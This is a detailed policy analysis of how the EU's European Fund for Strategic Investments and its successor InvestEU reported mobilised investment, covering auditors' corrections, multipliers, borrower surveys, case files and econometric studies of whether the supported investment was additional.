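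The largest correction concerns timing, because the EIB Group commits money to an investment fund well before that fund buys shares in any company. At the end of 2022, banks and funds in the small-firm window had yet to pass on €7.8 billion, 99% of it in equity products. The Group had already applied its ratios to this money and counted €77.4 billion of investment, almost €10 for every euro that had yet to reach a firm. Equity operations in the small-firm window made up €87.3 billion of the reported total, so most of that €87.3 billion was still a forecast. The Commission's budget documents nevertheless described the total as "investments made by final recipients".

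Much of this money may still reach companies, since investment funds normally spread their purchases over several years. A year later, however, the amount was almost unchanged at €77.1 billion. The two sides could also cite different texts on whether to count this money. Lawmakers had asked for investment "in the real economy", while EFSI's Steering Board later linked the target to contracts signed by the end of 2022.

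The €46.1 billion correction concerns investment that EFSI shared with older programmes. The EU already guaranteed loans to small firms through schemes such as COSME, for riskier firms, and InnovFin, for innovative ones, and EFSI topped these schemes up. Typically the older scheme covered the first losses on a bank's loans, and EFSI covered a further slice. In the infrastructure and innovation window, the Group's rules excluded investment that other EU programmes had mobilised, but in the small-firm window they let the Group credit all of it to EFSI.

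The auditors attributed investment to each programme in proportion to its share of the guarantees. The Group had reported that €5.3 billion of EU guarantees mobilised €127.7 billion of investment. Under the ceilings in the EFSI agreement, only €3.4 billion of those guarantees came from EFSI, or 63.9% when calculated from unrounded figures. They therefore attributed €81.6 billion of the investment to EFSI and the remaining €46.1 billion to the other programmes.

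This pro-rata rule is a convention that treats every euro of guarantee as equally useful. Because the older schemes took the first losses, a rule that accounted for risk would probably give EFSI a smaller share. One could also argue for a larger share, on the grounds that the older schemes would have run out of money without the top-up. In either case the investment may well have taken place, and the auditors object that it appeared in the wrong programme's accounts.

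The smaller corrections come from bookkeeping. The EIB had cancelled about €3 billion of its financing in 97 projects without revising the investment it had reported for them. The auditors reduced the investment proportionally for 66 of these, by €8.3 billion in total. Another 30 had since finished with €0.9 billion more investment than reported, and one was unchanged, so the net reduction was €7.4 billion. The EIB had also failed to update its records for other finished projects, which made the total €2.2 billion too low. The EIF reported loan guarantees as they stood on 30 September instead of 31 December, so it missed 24 portfolios that closed below their earlier estimates.

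The auditors also doubted the underlying records. Of the 146 tables in the 2022 operational report on the small-firm window, 11 contained wrong amounts and 9 had gaps. The EIB had also put €4 billion of its own money into that window, to which the Group attributed €46.8 billion of investment, but it reported these operations only in aggregate. The auditors therefore could not check whether the Group had calculated the indicators for the whole of EFSI correctly, and the €131 billion covers only the error they could measure.

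### What multiplier is left

The auditors did not publish a corrected multiplier, but their figures give a rough one. Subtracting €130.7 billion from the reported €503 billion leaves €372.3 billion, or 74% of the total. Applying that percentage to the reported multiplier of 16.08 gives about 12.

This calculation is somewhat harsh on EFSI because it removes the investment expected from money that had not reached firms but keeps the public contribution behind that money. If all that money eventually produces the investment the Group forecast, the total will be about €450 billion and the multiplier about 14. The planners' figure of 15 was therefore too optimistic, but it was closer than the 5 to 7 that Société Générale's analysts cited from an earlier EU scheme, at least as a count of investment in supported projects.

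Neither multiplier, 12 or 14, measures how much investment EFSI caused. The auditors removed investment that had not yet happened or that belonged to another programme, but the €372.3 billion still includes the full cost of projects that EFSI only enlarged. If 40% of that investment would have gone ahead anyway, each public euro brought about roughly €7 of new investment, compared with a little over €1 if 90% would have. The multiplier would be 12 in both cases. Estimating that percentage requires other evidence, such as the auditors' 2019 survey of borrowers about alternative finance.

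### How much of the money was private

EFSI's founders mainly wanted to attract private money, and the law required the fund to maximise it where possible. According to the European Court of Auditors, the EIB Group reported €362.6 billion of private finance at the end of 2022, or 72% of the total. Lawmakers had set no target against which to judge this share.

The Group calculated private finance by subtracting public funding from investment mobilised, so the private share is based on the same inflated total. At the end of 2023, the Group reported €331.8 billion of private finance, or 67% of the total. Total investment had fallen by €8 billion over the year and private finance by almost €31 billion. The auditors listed both figures without explaining the drop.

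The calculation also counts a company's own spending as private finance mobilised, which would matter a great deal for an AI fund. Suppose a public fund lent €1 billion toward a €20 billion data centre that a large technology company was ready to pay for from its own cash. Under EFSI's rules, the fund could report €19 billion of private finance mobilised, although the company had only replaced €1 billion of its own money with a cheaper loan.

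### How the Commission, the EIB and the Council replied

In their joint 2019 reply to the European Court of Auditors, the Commission and the EIB argued that investment mobilised, when calculated in advance, is by definition "an estimate at approval, not an over or under-statement", since they would revise it at completion. That is a fair defence of a forecast, but it is less convincing for the 2020 announcement, in which the Commission presented the same kind of estimate as an achievement.

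They also held that once the Investment Committee had accepted a project as additional, all of its eligible cost should count. The EIB considered it practically impossible to establish what would have happened otherwise, because the financial market is so fragmented. The two institutions left open a later statistical analysis if the data allowed. They did accept the auditors' recommendations on counting, and said they had already updated the rules to prevent double counting.

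*Council conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No. 07/2025* (2025) gives the best summary of the reaction to the 2025 audit. The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, praised EFSI for using the EU budget efficiently but stressed that estimates of its impact should be accurate. It attributed most of the gap between the two totals to their different methods, because the Commission counts the investment it expects from signed contracts and the auditors count only financing that has reached firms. The Commission said that investment shared with other programmes is difficult to separate when several guarantees cover the same loans, but the Council replied that accurate attribution still mattered.

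EFSI missed its target even if the Commission is right on both of these points. If the money that has not reached firms counts in full, but the auditors are right about the other programmes, the total is about €450 billion. If the Commission is also right about the other programmes, correcting the bookkeeping errors still lowers the total to about €496 billion. The shortfall is therefore between 1% and 26%, without accounting for how much of the investment EFSI caused.

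The Commission accepted most of the auditors' recommendations, at least in part. It agreed to disclose how much signed financing had not yet reached firms and told the Council it was willing to consider assessing additionality after the fact in future programmes.

### Whether InvestEU counts differently

The reported results for InvestEU, EFSI's successor, are on a similar scale. In June 2026 the European Commission and the EIB Group announced that it had already mobilised €400 billion. The European Court of Auditors noted that the Commission originally proposed, in June 2018, a €38 billion guarantee that would mobilise an estimated €650 billion. By November 2020 the planned guarantee had shrunk to €26.2 billion and the expected investment to about €370 billion. In November 2025 the European Parliament approved an increase in the guarantee to €29.1 billion (Agence Europe, *European Parliament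 gives green light to increasing financial capacity of InvestEU programme*, 2025). EIB President Nadia Calviño put the multiplier at 15 (European Business Magazine, *EU and EIB Add €22 Billion to InvestEU*), the same ratio the Commission promised for EFSI in 2014.

Much of this investment has also yet to happen. According to EIB figures recorded in European Commission minutes, by the end of August 2025 the bank had approved almost €30 billion of InvestEU financing, signed €18.11 billion and paid out just over €7 billion. It reported €117.3 billion of investment mobilised. The small share paid out suggests that a large part of the €117.3 billion was still expected investment, although the €7 billion does not measure total investment to date, because other investors may have spent their share of a project before the EIB paid out its loan.

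Counter Balance's *How InvestEU Undermines The Just Transition* makes the same objection to an earlier official total of nearly €300 billion. The coalition argues that the total rests on estimates, that only a fraction of the investment has materialised, and that no one has comprehensively assessed how much of it is new.

The European Commission published its interim evaluation of InvestEU in September 2024, drawing on a study by the consultancy ICF, which had also evaluated EFSI in 2018. The evaluation covered the programme up to the end of 2023 and included additionality among its criteria (European Commission, 2024). Its main findings appear in the recitals of the law that later enlarged InvestEU, reproduced by EU Monitor. The evaluators considered budgetary guarantees inherently efficient for the EU budget and found the programme well on track to mobilise investment, with a notable expected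 impact on the economy. They also found that InvestEU had approved so much so early that some products might have no room for new operations after 2025. Most of these findings concern progress and forecasts, and few projects can have been complete at that stage.

Since 2018 the EU's Financial Regulation has defined the multiplier effect for all programmes as investment by eligible final recipients divided by the EU contribution. According to the Council of the European Union, InvestEU also discloses how much signed financing has not yet reached firms. Outsiders can therefore see part of the gap between the headline figure and actual spending.

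Attribution should also be easier, because InvestEU brings together 14 EU schemes that the Commission used to manage separately. But under the 2025 amendment, the EIB Group can combine InvestEU with money left over from EFSI and other older programmes, so the same investment could again be counted under two programmes. The European Court of Auditors recommended that the Commission stop crediting InvestEU with investment that another EU instrument had mobilised, even where one product combines the two, and that it adopt a method for partly cancelled projects. It set a 2026 deadline for both.

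The Commission does not appear to have published a revised method for InvestEU that makes these two changes. The auditors' recommendation to leave money that has not reached firms out of a fund's total applies only to future programmes, not to InvestEU, so the first fund to follow it could be the European Competitiveness Fund, planned for 2028.

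## Would the projects have gone ahead anyway? Surveys, case files and official evaluations

Auditors and evaluators estimated how many projects would have gone ahead without EFSI mostly by asking the companies and banks that took part. In two surveys, about a third of the EIB's clients in the infrastructure and innovation window indicated that they had not needed the fund.

### What borrowers said

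For its 2019 audit, the European Court of Auditors surveyed the project promoters and financial intermediaries that had signed contracts with the EIB in this window. Of the 86 that replied, 27 (31%) said they could have financed their project fully from other sources. The other 59 (69%) said that without EFSI they could not have carried it out to the same extent, in the same time, or at all.

Among the 27 respondents with alternatives to the EIB, who could give more than one reason for choosing it, 88% mentioned its lower cost, 52% its longer repayment period and 30% its experience and non-financial help. For most of these companies, EFSI worked as a discount on borrowing. For example, a company that could borrow at 3% elsewhere but pays the EIB 2% would build the same plant and save the difference in interest.

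Among the 59, 62% mentioned the bank's experience and non-financial help, 58% the cost and 50% the repayment period. Only 25% said the EIB's involvement had lowered the risk to other investors, although EFSI's planners had expected private money to come in largely for that reason.

The European Investment Bank's *Evaluation of the European Fund for Strategic Investments* (2018) contains a more detailed survey. A specialist firm telephoned clients for the bank's independent evaluation division in September and October 2017, and 94 of the 156 it contacted replied. The evaluators estimated that without the fund, 16% of the projects would have stopped, 51% would have been smaller or slower, and 33% would have gone ahead unchanged.

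For the small-firm window, the evaluators used an online survey that the Commission had run among firms with loans guaranteed by COSME, one of the schemes that EFSI topped up. Respondents said that, without the support, about 34% of their projects would have stopped and 42% would have been smaller or slower. Small firms usually have fewer ways to raise money, so they plausibly needed the support more. But only 359 of the 3,870 firms contacted replied, and they may not be typical.

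| Survey | Replies | Would have stopped, shrunk or slowed | Would have gone ahead unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors, infrastructure and innovation | 86 | 69% | 31% |
| EIB evaluators, infrastructure and innovation | 94 | 67% | 33% |
| – loans and other debt | 73 | 63% | 37% |
| – equity | 21 | 81% | 19% |
| Commission, small firms with COSME guarantees | 359 | 76% | 24% |

The lower deadweight for equity fits the usual view that risky shareholdings are harder to finance than loans to established companies. But the 19% represents only four projects, so one different answer would have moved it by about five points.

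None of the surveys included a question about how much smaller the projects would have been without EFSI, and the estimate of how much investment the fund caused depends heavily on this. If all projects in the infrastructure and innovation window cost the same, and the "smaller or slower" ones would have reached half their size without EFSI, the fund caused about 42% of the investment. If they would have reached 80% of their size, it caused about 26%. For small firms, the same assumptions give 55% and 42%. Applied to the corrected multiplier of about 12, these percentages imply between €3 and €7 of new investment for each public euro. This range is rough and relies on the respondents' own accounts.

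### How far to trust the answers

Evaluators at the European Investment Bank recognised that clients might misreport how much they had needed the money. Some might exaggerate their need to confirm that they had deserved the funding, while others might understate it to appear financially strong. The evaluators promised anonymity to reduce both temptations.

The two biases would not cancel out even if they were equally common, because far more respondents said they needed EFSI than said they did not. If a fifth of each group in the auditors' survey had misreported, 12 of the 59 that claimed to need EFSI would not have needed it, and 5 of the 27 that denied needing it would have. The number of projects that did not need EFSI would rise from 27 to 34, or 40% of the total.

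A client hoping for another EIB loan has a reason to say that the last one mattered, particularly since the law made additionality a condition of support. The finance director of a listed company has a reason to say that plenty of other investors were interested. It is hard to say which incentive is stronger. The outside auditors' survey and the bank's own evaluation survey gave almost identical results. Because clients might be franker with outside auditors, this is mild evidence that they were not flattering the bank, although many of the same clients may have answered both surveys in the same way.

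The evaluators' method of sorting the answers probably made EFSI look more necessary than it was. They counted a project in the infrastructure and innovation window as one that would have stopped if the client met any one of three conditions: it had applied for private finance and failed to get it, had gone to the EIB because no market finance was available, or would have cancelled the project without the EIB. A company with plenty of cash could meet the first condition if it had failed to get a bank loan. The evaluators put a client in the "smaller or slower" group if it thought private investors were unlikely to provide the same sum in the same time, even if a public bank would have lent it the money. Considering only the effect of the sorting, the 33% is therefore closer to a minimum than a central estimate.

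The evaluators also reported that 98% of loan clients had received something from the EIB that the market could not have matched. This is a much weaker test, because they asked about more than 20 features, from the interest rate to the speed of approval, and a client had to name only one. The most common was the reputational benefit of EIB funding (83%), which may well help a company attract other lenders. But 66% said they could not have got a comparable cost of funding, and any subsidised loan would pass the test for that reason alone.

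With 86 or 94 replies, chance alone could shift any of these figures by about ten percentage points either way. The surveys also counted projects rather than euros, so if large companies with good access to finance had the biggest projects, more than a third of the money went to deadweight.

### A gas utility and a hybrid bond

The European Court of Auditors reviewed 15 early operations for its 2019 audit. Two of them financed energy companies, and both projects would have gone ahead without EFSI.

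The first borrower was a gas transmission and distribution company. The EIB lent it about half the cost of its investment programme for 2015 to 2018. The EIB justified using the guarantee by citing the company's credit risk and the loan's 20-year term, which meant the company would repay its other lenders first. It also expected the loan to encourage other banks and institutional investors to lend to the company.

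These investors were already lending to the company. According to the European Court of Auditors, it had recently sold two unsecured bonds worth €0.9 billion in total, with terms of up to 12 years, and had arranged a credit line with commercial banks. Its representatives told the auditors they could have raised the money elsewhere, but the EIB offered a longer term, a better type of interest rate and a lower cost. They had also considered a national promotional bank, but its terms were less attractive.

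The EIB replied that few households and businesses in the country used gas, that the project would replace more polluting fuels, and that it would not have found finance without EFSI. The first two points are reasons to want the project, but the third conflicts with what the borrower said. A 20-year loan suits gas pipes better than a 12-year bond because the company does not have to refinance them partway through their life, but this benefit does not prove that the company would have left the pipes unbuilt without the loan. The company was also a new EIB client, which shows why Molterer's figure that three in four clients were new is weak evidence of additionality.

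The second borrower was a large listed energy company that had borrowed from the EIB several times before. The EIB's board had already approved an ordinary loan for the company's investment programme, outside the special activities category, but the EIB never signed it. Instead, it offered the company a hybrid bond for the same amount, backed by the EFSI guarantee.

A hybrid bond is a loan with some features of equity. The investor ranks behind almost all other creditors, and rating agencies treat part of the sum, in this case 50%, as equity, so the company can borrow without appearing much more indebted. The bond gave the EIB weaker protection than the loan, so the operation's risk rating moved into the special activities category, which made the operation additional under the 2015 rules. The company and its programme had not changed, and the auditors concluded that the project had not needed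 EFSI.

The EIB reasonably argued that the bond was more additional than a loan because it left the company room to borrow for other investments. The bank's evaluators studied a similar hybrid bond and concluded that without it the company would have looked for other finance and probably cut or delayed spending elsewhere. But the extra investment would then be in those other projects, which nobody measured, while the official total included the cost of the programme named in the contract.

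The European Investment Bank's evaluators found other mixed cases among the 15 projects they visited. One operation financed a telecommunications company's broadband network. About 30% of the operation extended the network to thinly populated areas that private companies had little reason to serve. The rest helped the country's leading operator upgrade its existing network, and the market could have financed that upgrade.

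The evaluators also found projects that appeared to need the fund. One innovative company had raised research grants and early private investment and had listed on the stock exchange, but still could not finance its long-term research. Banks offered too little money for too short a time, and potential investors wanted terms the company considered too aggressive. The EIB provided quasi-equity, a loan whose return depends on how well the company does, which did not dilute the existing owners. In another case, a new investment team had raised less than it needed, all from its home country, and the EIB Group's participation helped it attract investors from other member states. The evaluators chose their cases for variety, so these examples show that some projects needed the fund, but not how common such projects were.

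### Why high risk was a poor test of additionality

The 2015 law treated special activities as additional by definition. The EIB already graded the risk of every loan, so it could apply this test before signing a contract. Finding out what other lenders would have offered is much harder. The test also made some sense, because without a guarantee the bank might have refused loans riskier than it normally accepts.

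EFSI did make the European Investment Bank (EIB) take more risk. The bank reported that its higher-risk "special activities" rose from €7 billion in 2014 (9% of the Group's new contracts) to €20 billion in 2017 (29%). But total lending stayed roughly the same. Unless the bank would otherwise have cut its lending, some of the new risky loans must have replaced ordinary ones.

The test does not show what the market would have done, because it compares the EIB's lending only with the EIB's own usual lending. The gas company's loan was risky by the EIB's standards, but bond investors were buying the same company's debt. The result also depends as much on the contract terms as on the project. The EIB could turn an ordinary loan into a special activity by lengthening it or giving up security, as it did in effect with the hybrid bond.

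Even where private investors refuse a project, the reason may not be a market failure. The EIB's evaluators pointed out that investors may judge the likely return too low for the risk. A public guarantee would make such a project happen, so the project would count as additional, but the money might have achieved more elsewhere.

In addition to the risk rating, the bank's staff wrote an explanation of why each project needed support, and the evaluators reviewed 137 of these files. Staff claimed in 95% of them that the project addressed a market failure. The evaluators rated the depth of argument as excellent in only 15% of files and satisfactory in 81%. In some, staff mentioned a market failure without explaining how it affected the borrower. The auditors found files in which staff had cited the EIB's more favourable terms as the justification, and by that reasoning almost any subsidy would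 count as additional.

The EIB fairly objected that the auditors had sampled projects from EFSI's first year, and said it had since strengthened its appraisals. The 2017 amendment added indications of additionality besides high risk, such as taking a junior position or financing projects across borders. In 2025 the European Court of Auditors found that nobody had set targets for these features, and that the EIB Group's reports did not show how many loans were junior or how many operations crossed borders. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the amendment changed.

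### Bruegel's comparison with ordinary EIB projects

In 2016, Claeys and Leandro at Bruegel compared the 55 EFSI infrastructure and innovation projects on which the EIB had published details with the bank's earlier projects. They used each project's name and short description to look for a similar one that the EIB had financed without EFSI.

They found a very similar project in 42 cases and a somewhat similar one in 10. They found no match for one project and had too little information about another. These add up to 54 of the 55 projects, and their article does not account for the last one. This hardly affects the result, since 42 is 76% of 55 and 78% of 54.

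One close match was the widening of the A6 motorway in Germany, which they paired with the widening of the A9 in the Netherlands, an EIB project from 2013. They also found earlier counterparts for EFSI's onshore and offshore wind farms. They rated a fund that renovated commercial buildings in the United Kingdom as only somewhat similar, because the EIB had previously financed the renovation of homes and public buildings. Only EcoTitanium, a plant to recycle titanium for aircraft, had no match.

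The EIB answered that its EFSI loans were riskier. A loan may be riskier because the project, such as a motorway, has less certain revenue, or because the bank lends for longer or accepts a junior position. The auditors later confirmed that the EFSI portfolio was riskier overall than the rest of the EIB's lending. But as the hybrid bond shows, the extra risk could come from the contract without any change in the project.

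Resemblance to past projects does not prove deadweight. The EIB may have financed one wind farm in 2013 and lacked the capacity to finance another in 2016. Its staff told the evaluators that the bank could have taken on some EFSI operations by itself, but that taking on all of them would have reduced its lending capacity and might have endangered its credit rating. Bruegel's comparison is better evidence against the claim that EFSI moved the EIB into new kinds of project, and it gives little evidence of whether private lenders would have financed the 42 projects.

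### What the official evaluations found

The EFSI law required the EIB to evaluate the fund regularly, and the Commission arranged separate reviews. Two reviews appeared in autumn 2016, when the fund was just over a year old. One was by the EIB's evaluators and the other by the accountancy firm Ernst & Young, which audited how the EIB and the Commission were applying the law. The European Court of Auditors later cited both as evidence that EFSI money was going disproportionately to some countries. The Commission listed additionality, geographical balance and transparency as the three main issues of the first year.

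In June 2018 the EIB's evaluators published the survey described above, and ICF published its evaluation for the Commission. According to the European Court of Auditors, both recommended a clearer definition of additionality. Both acknowledged that they had relied on participants' self-reported information, and that detecting crowding out would take a more rigorous method and better data. ICF noted that the COSME guarantees might compete with similar schemes that national and regional authorities ran with EU regional funds.

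The EIB's evaluators nevertheless concluded that EFSI operations had provided additionality in accordance with the law. This was almost true by definition, because the law counted special activities as additional and 98.8% of the operations were special activities. Yet a third of the surveyed infrastructure and innovation projects would have gone ahead unchanged. The evaluators did warn that pursuing the volume target could reduce additionality, which they considered more important for long-term growth.

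The European Investment Bank's *Evaluation of the European Fund for Strategic Investments* (2021) covered 2018 to 2020, when the stricter 2017 rules applied. The evaluators again surveyed project promoters and financial intermediaries, and asked what had made the bank's offer attractive. They also confirmed that in the small-firm window every operation under an approved product type counted as additional, so the Investment Committee did not assess operations individually.

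The Commission published the last evaluation in 2022, with a supporting study by outside researchers. The Commission conceded that some projects would have gone ahead without EFSI, though more slowly or on a smaller scale. The researchers concluded that EFSI could not be credited with all the investment it shared with older guarantee schemes. But the Commission did not estimate how much investment EFSI had caused. It told the auditors that it lacked timely data for a full comparison with what would have happened without EFSI, because investment funds would still be buying companies long after EFSI closed.

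Evaluators did find clear evidence that EFSI displaced other financing within the EU's own budget. The Connecting Europe Facility, an EU programme for transport, energy and digital networks, already had a loan instrument when EFSI began. EFSI had broader eligibility rules and could finance many of the same projects, so it took over part of that instrument's business. The Commission accepted that there was a "substitution effect" and worked with the EIB to move the older instrument toward more innovative projects.

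EFSI had the opposite effect on the guarantee schemes for small firms. Demand for COSME and InnovFin guarantees exceeded their budgets, and the EIB's evaluators found that the schemes could not have met this demand between 2016 and 2018 without EFSI. The extra money let them offer more guarantees sooner. EFSI was therefore additional to other public support, but this does not establish whether the banks would have lent to the same firms without any guarantee.

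### What banks and investment funds told the auditors

For its 2025 audit, the European Court of Auditors asked intermediaries whether the projects would have gone ahead anyway. It sent questionnaires to 31 of the 728 banks and funds in the small-firm window, and all 31 replied. The auditors chose the sample to illustrate different products and countries, so the answers do not represent the whole group.

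Nineteen of the 31 provided loans or guarantees. Ten of them (53%) said EFSI had allowed them to finance projects that would otherwise have been ineligible. The other twelve were equity funds. Nine of them (75%) said EFSI had let them offer more equity, and eleven (92%) said the European Investment Fund's participation had attracted other investors.

The intermediaries had good reason to give these favourable answers, since the fund managers benefited from the European Investment Fund's money and may want it again. They may also have been right, because a new fund often needs one respected investor before others will join. The answers on loans are less impressive. While 95% of intermediaries said that EFSI had allowed them to offer clients better conditions, only about half of the lenders said it had let them finance projects they would otherwise have had to turn down.

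One lender in southern Europe told the auditors that its medium-sized clients paid an average of 4.19% on loans with an EFSI-backed InnovFin guarantee and 5.54% on its usual loans to innovative companies. The guaranteed loans were also about twice as large, at €633,000 against €318,000. The guarantee may have let these firms borrow and invest more, or the lender may have placed larger or stronger clients in the guaranteed portfolio. The averages are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

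These answers did not change the auditors' conclusion that additionality was "not sufficiently demonstrated". The main justification for claiming additionality was still the projects' high risk, and none of the official evaluations had tested whether EFSI caused the investment. The Commission considered a retrospective statistical analysis but had not carried one out by the end of 2024, six years after both 2018 evaluations called for more rigorous methods.

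Its explanation that the data would come too late is convincing for equity funds, which may hold companies for a decade, but less convincing for loans to small firms, most of which file accounts every year. Researchers can compare firms that received a guaranteed loan with similar firms that did not, as economists have done for several other public lending schemes.

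## What studies with comparison groups found about public loans and guarantees

Economists usually estimate a loan's effect by comparing firms that received it with similar firms that did not. Frayman (2026), in *The European Fund for Strategic Investments (EFSI)*, made this comparison for EFSI's own loans, and economists working with the EIB Group have made it for related schemes. They all found that supported firms invested more than their peers. This is stronger evidence than the surveys of borrowers, but its reliability depends on how similar the comparison firms were to the supported ones.

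### How the comparison works

Firms that receive public loans often differ from other firms before they borrow. *Economic impact assessment of the COSME Loan Guarantee Facility* (Bertoni, Colombo and Quas, 2025) examines EU-guaranteed loans to small firms in Belgium, France and Italy. In the year before the loan, the borrowers' sales were growing about three times as fast as those of other small firms with a similar mix of ages and industries. A simple comparison of the two groups would therefore credit the loan with growth that had started before it.

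Matching deals with part of this problem by comparing each borrower with one or more firms that looked similar before the loan. Exact matches are rare, so researchers usually estimate each firm's chance of receiving a loan from its size, debts, cash, age and past growth, then pair firms with nearly equal chances. A borrower with an estimated chance of 30% would be paired with a firm that also had a chance of about 30% but did not borrow under the scheme.

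Researchers then compare how much the two groups changed, a method they call difference-in-differences. For example, suppose the average firm in each group owned these amounts of machinery and buildings:

| | Before the loan | Three years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with the loan | €100,000 | €150,000 | +€50,000 |
| Matched firms without it | €90,000 | €120,000 | +€30,000 |

The matched firms added €30,000 without the loan, so the loan's estimated effect is the remaining €20,000. Published studies usually use percentage growth instead of euros, so that a few large firms do not dominate the average.

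The estimate is right only if the borrowers would also have added €30,000 without the loan, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Suppose many borrowers sought the loan because they had just won large orders and needed machines to fill them. If they would have found €45,000 elsewhere, the loan's true effect is €5,000. Matching does not remove this error, because researchers match firms on past accounts, which do not record new orders.

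Researchers can at least check whether the groups were growing at the same rate before the loan. After matching, Bertoni and colleagues found almost identical growth in tangible fixed assets, such as machines and buildings, in the year before the loan. But the check covered only one year and could not show what the firms were planning.

### EFSI's large loans to companies

Frayman applied difference-in-differences to data on companies that had borrowed from the EIB. He found that the loans led to "substantial additional growth in recipients' fixed assets", meaning property that a company keeps for years. He describes this as the first causal evidence on large loans that a state investment bank makes directly to firms. Frayman wrote the article at the London School of Economics, not inside the EIB Group, and published it in the *Journal of Economic Policy Reform*.

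The surveys also gave the most reason for doubt about direct loans, since about a third of clients in the infrastructure and innovation window indicated that they had not needed EFSI.

Measuring a company's whole balance sheet avoids a weakness in the EIB's own count. If a cheap EIB loan only replaces a company's own cash, the company's fixed assets grow no faster than they would have without the loan. The balance sheet can also include benefits that the count misses. For example, the energy company that sold the EIB a hybrid bond may have used its spare borrowing capacity for other projects, which would appear among its assets. If the comparison is sound, Frayman's result is therefore good evidence against the harshest view of EFSI, that it merely relabeled investment that would have happened anyway.

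The result is still compatible with a lot of deadweight. Suppose the EIB lends to nine companies of equal size. Three would have invested just as much without the loan, and the other six end up with 30% more fixed assets than they would have had. The average effect is 20%, although a third of the loans did not increase investment. The survey answers can therefore be accurate even if the average effect is substantial.

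Frayman tested whether EFSI caused investment, which no official evaluation had done, so his study partly answers the auditors' doubts about additionality. It does not confirm the headline figure of €503 billion, because it found faster growth in fixed assets but did not estimate how many euros of extra investment each euro of public risk produced. The study also does not affect the auditors' €131 billion correction, which is about what investment to count rather than what caused it.

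The timing of investment is a serious problem for this kind of study because companies apply to the EIB when they have a project to finance. The gas utility in the auditors' 2019 sample, for example, borrowed for a four-year investment programme that it said it could have financed elsewhere. Even without the loan, its fixed assets would probably have grown faster in those years than those of a similar utility that had just finished its own programme, and the gap would show up in a difference-in-differences estimate as an effect of the loan. Matching companies on past growth does little to fix this, because large companies often invest in bursts.

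Good comparison firms are also harder to find among large companies. A researcher studying small workshops can choose from hundreds of thousands of others, but a country may have only one gas transmission company. A company created to build a single motorway has no earlier accounts. The method therefore works best for established companies, which tend to have the widest choice of lenders.

### Guaranteed loans to small firms

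Bertoni and colleagues studied COSME loan guarantees, which EFSI topped up. They compared the recipients of 91,717 guaranteed loans made from 2015 to 2021 with matched firms, measuring growth from the end of the year before the loan to the end of the second year after it.

| Outcome over three years | Guaranteed firms compared with matched firms |
|---|---|
| Tangible fixed assets | +24.7 points |
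| Intangible fixed assets, such as software and patents | +52.3 points |
| Staff costs | +7.8 points |
| Total assets | +6.9 points |
| Sales | +5.4 points |
| Sales per euro of staff costs | −€0.23 |

The report gives 8.0 points for total assets, but its coefficient of 0.067 corresponds to 6.9. The percentages for fixed assets are large because the starting amounts are small. For a firm with machines worth €60,000, an extra 24.7 points is about €15,000. The figure for intangible assets is the least reliable, because the matched firms' intangible assets had been growing faster than the borrowers' before the loan.

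Productivity grew more slowly in the guaranteed firms because their staff costs rose faster than their sales. Before the loan they had sold €8.18 for each euro of staff costs, so a loss of 23 cents is nearly 3%. A firm that hires and buys machines before orders arrive will look less productive for a while. However, the sales advantage did not last. Four or more years after the loan, the guaranteed firms' sales were growing slightly more slowly than those of matched firms, while their tangible assets were still growing about 5% a year faster. Some firms received several guaranteed loans, which may explain part of this. The same pattern would appear if banks had chosen firms whose owners were keener to expand.

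The effect on total assets was largest in the smallest firms, and the youngest firms gained most on nearly every measure. In a companion study of Greece, Poland, Spain and Romania, Bertoni, Colombo and Quas (2025) also found that guaranteed firms outgrew their peers, and the gain in total assets was about twice as large. They suggest that guarantees have larger effects where firms face harder economic and financial conditions.

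The three-country sample does not represent the scheme well. Banks made 581,365 guaranteed loans in the three countries, but the researchers had complete accounts for only about 16% of them. French firms received 57% of the loans but make up 12% of the sample, while Italian firms make up 87%. The sample also excludes firms less than two years old because they had too few accounts, although the researchers expect guarantees to help such firms most.

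To measure additionality, one would compare firms with guaranteed loans to similar firms with ordinary loans. Bertoni and colleagues acknowledge that their main estimate cannot make this comparison. As a partial substitute, they looked for firms whose ratio of loans to assets had jumped by more than five percentage points in a year, and found such a jump in 14% of the guaranteed firms and 9% of the matched ones. Matched firms with a jump increased their tangible assets by about 5 points more than matched firms without one. For guaranteed firms, the gain was about 25 points without a jump and 26 points with one.

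Bertoni and colleagues conclude that even small guaranteed loans help. Oddly, though, the gain was almost the same whether or not the firm borrowed heavily. The threshold for heavy borrowing may miss moderate loans, since a firm with loans worth 30% of its assets could borrow another 7% and invest all of it without crossing the threshold. Or firms that apply for guaranteed loans may already be preparing to expand, and would outgrow firms that only look similar in the data. In that case, much of the 25-point gain would have happened without the loans.

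### The EIB's lending through banks

The EIB also lends to commercial banks on favourable terms and requires them to pass part of the advantage on to smaller firms, through lower interest rates or longer repayment periods. *Impact assessment of the EIB's intermediated lending to businesses* (Sinnott, Gatti and van der Wielen, 2023) compared 96,830 firms that received such loans between 2008 and 2017 with similar firms from a pool of over two million. Over the three years after the loan, the borrowers' tangible fixed assets were on average 15.3% higher relative to the comparison group, and the gap reached 21.5% in the third year. Employment was 5.4% higher on average.

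Sinnott and colleagues also report a 5.3% rise in productivity, but they measured it by value added (a firm's output minus the goods and services it buys). Employment rose by about the same percentage, so value added per worker may hardly have changed. In that respect, the result is closer than it first appears to the slower productivity growth in the guarantee study.

The comparison firms in this study could still have other finance, including ordinary bank loans, so the estimate measures the difference between having an EIB-backed loan and having whatever else was available. This is closer to additionality than a comparison with firms that could not borrow at all. Sinnott and colleagues also cite earlier EIB research that linked longer loan terms and lower prices to larger gains in investment. If that link is causal, a cheaper loan can lead to some additional investment even at a firm that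 has other lenders.

Smaller firms again responded more. Compared with mid-caps (250 to 3,000 employees), micro firms increased investment by 11% more, small firms by 9% more and medium-sized firms by 6% more. Firms in less developed regions also gained more. An earlier EIB study, *Making a difference* (Gereben, Wolski and Amamou, 2020), found larger effects in central, eastern and southern Europe than in the west and north.

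Methods have improved over time. Because firms borrowed in different years, a careless design can compare a 2014 borrower with a 2010 borrower whose earlier loan may still be affecting its growth. In *The Impact of Government-backed Lending to Corporates*, van der Wielen (2024) built a separate comparison group for each year's borrowers and then pooled the results.

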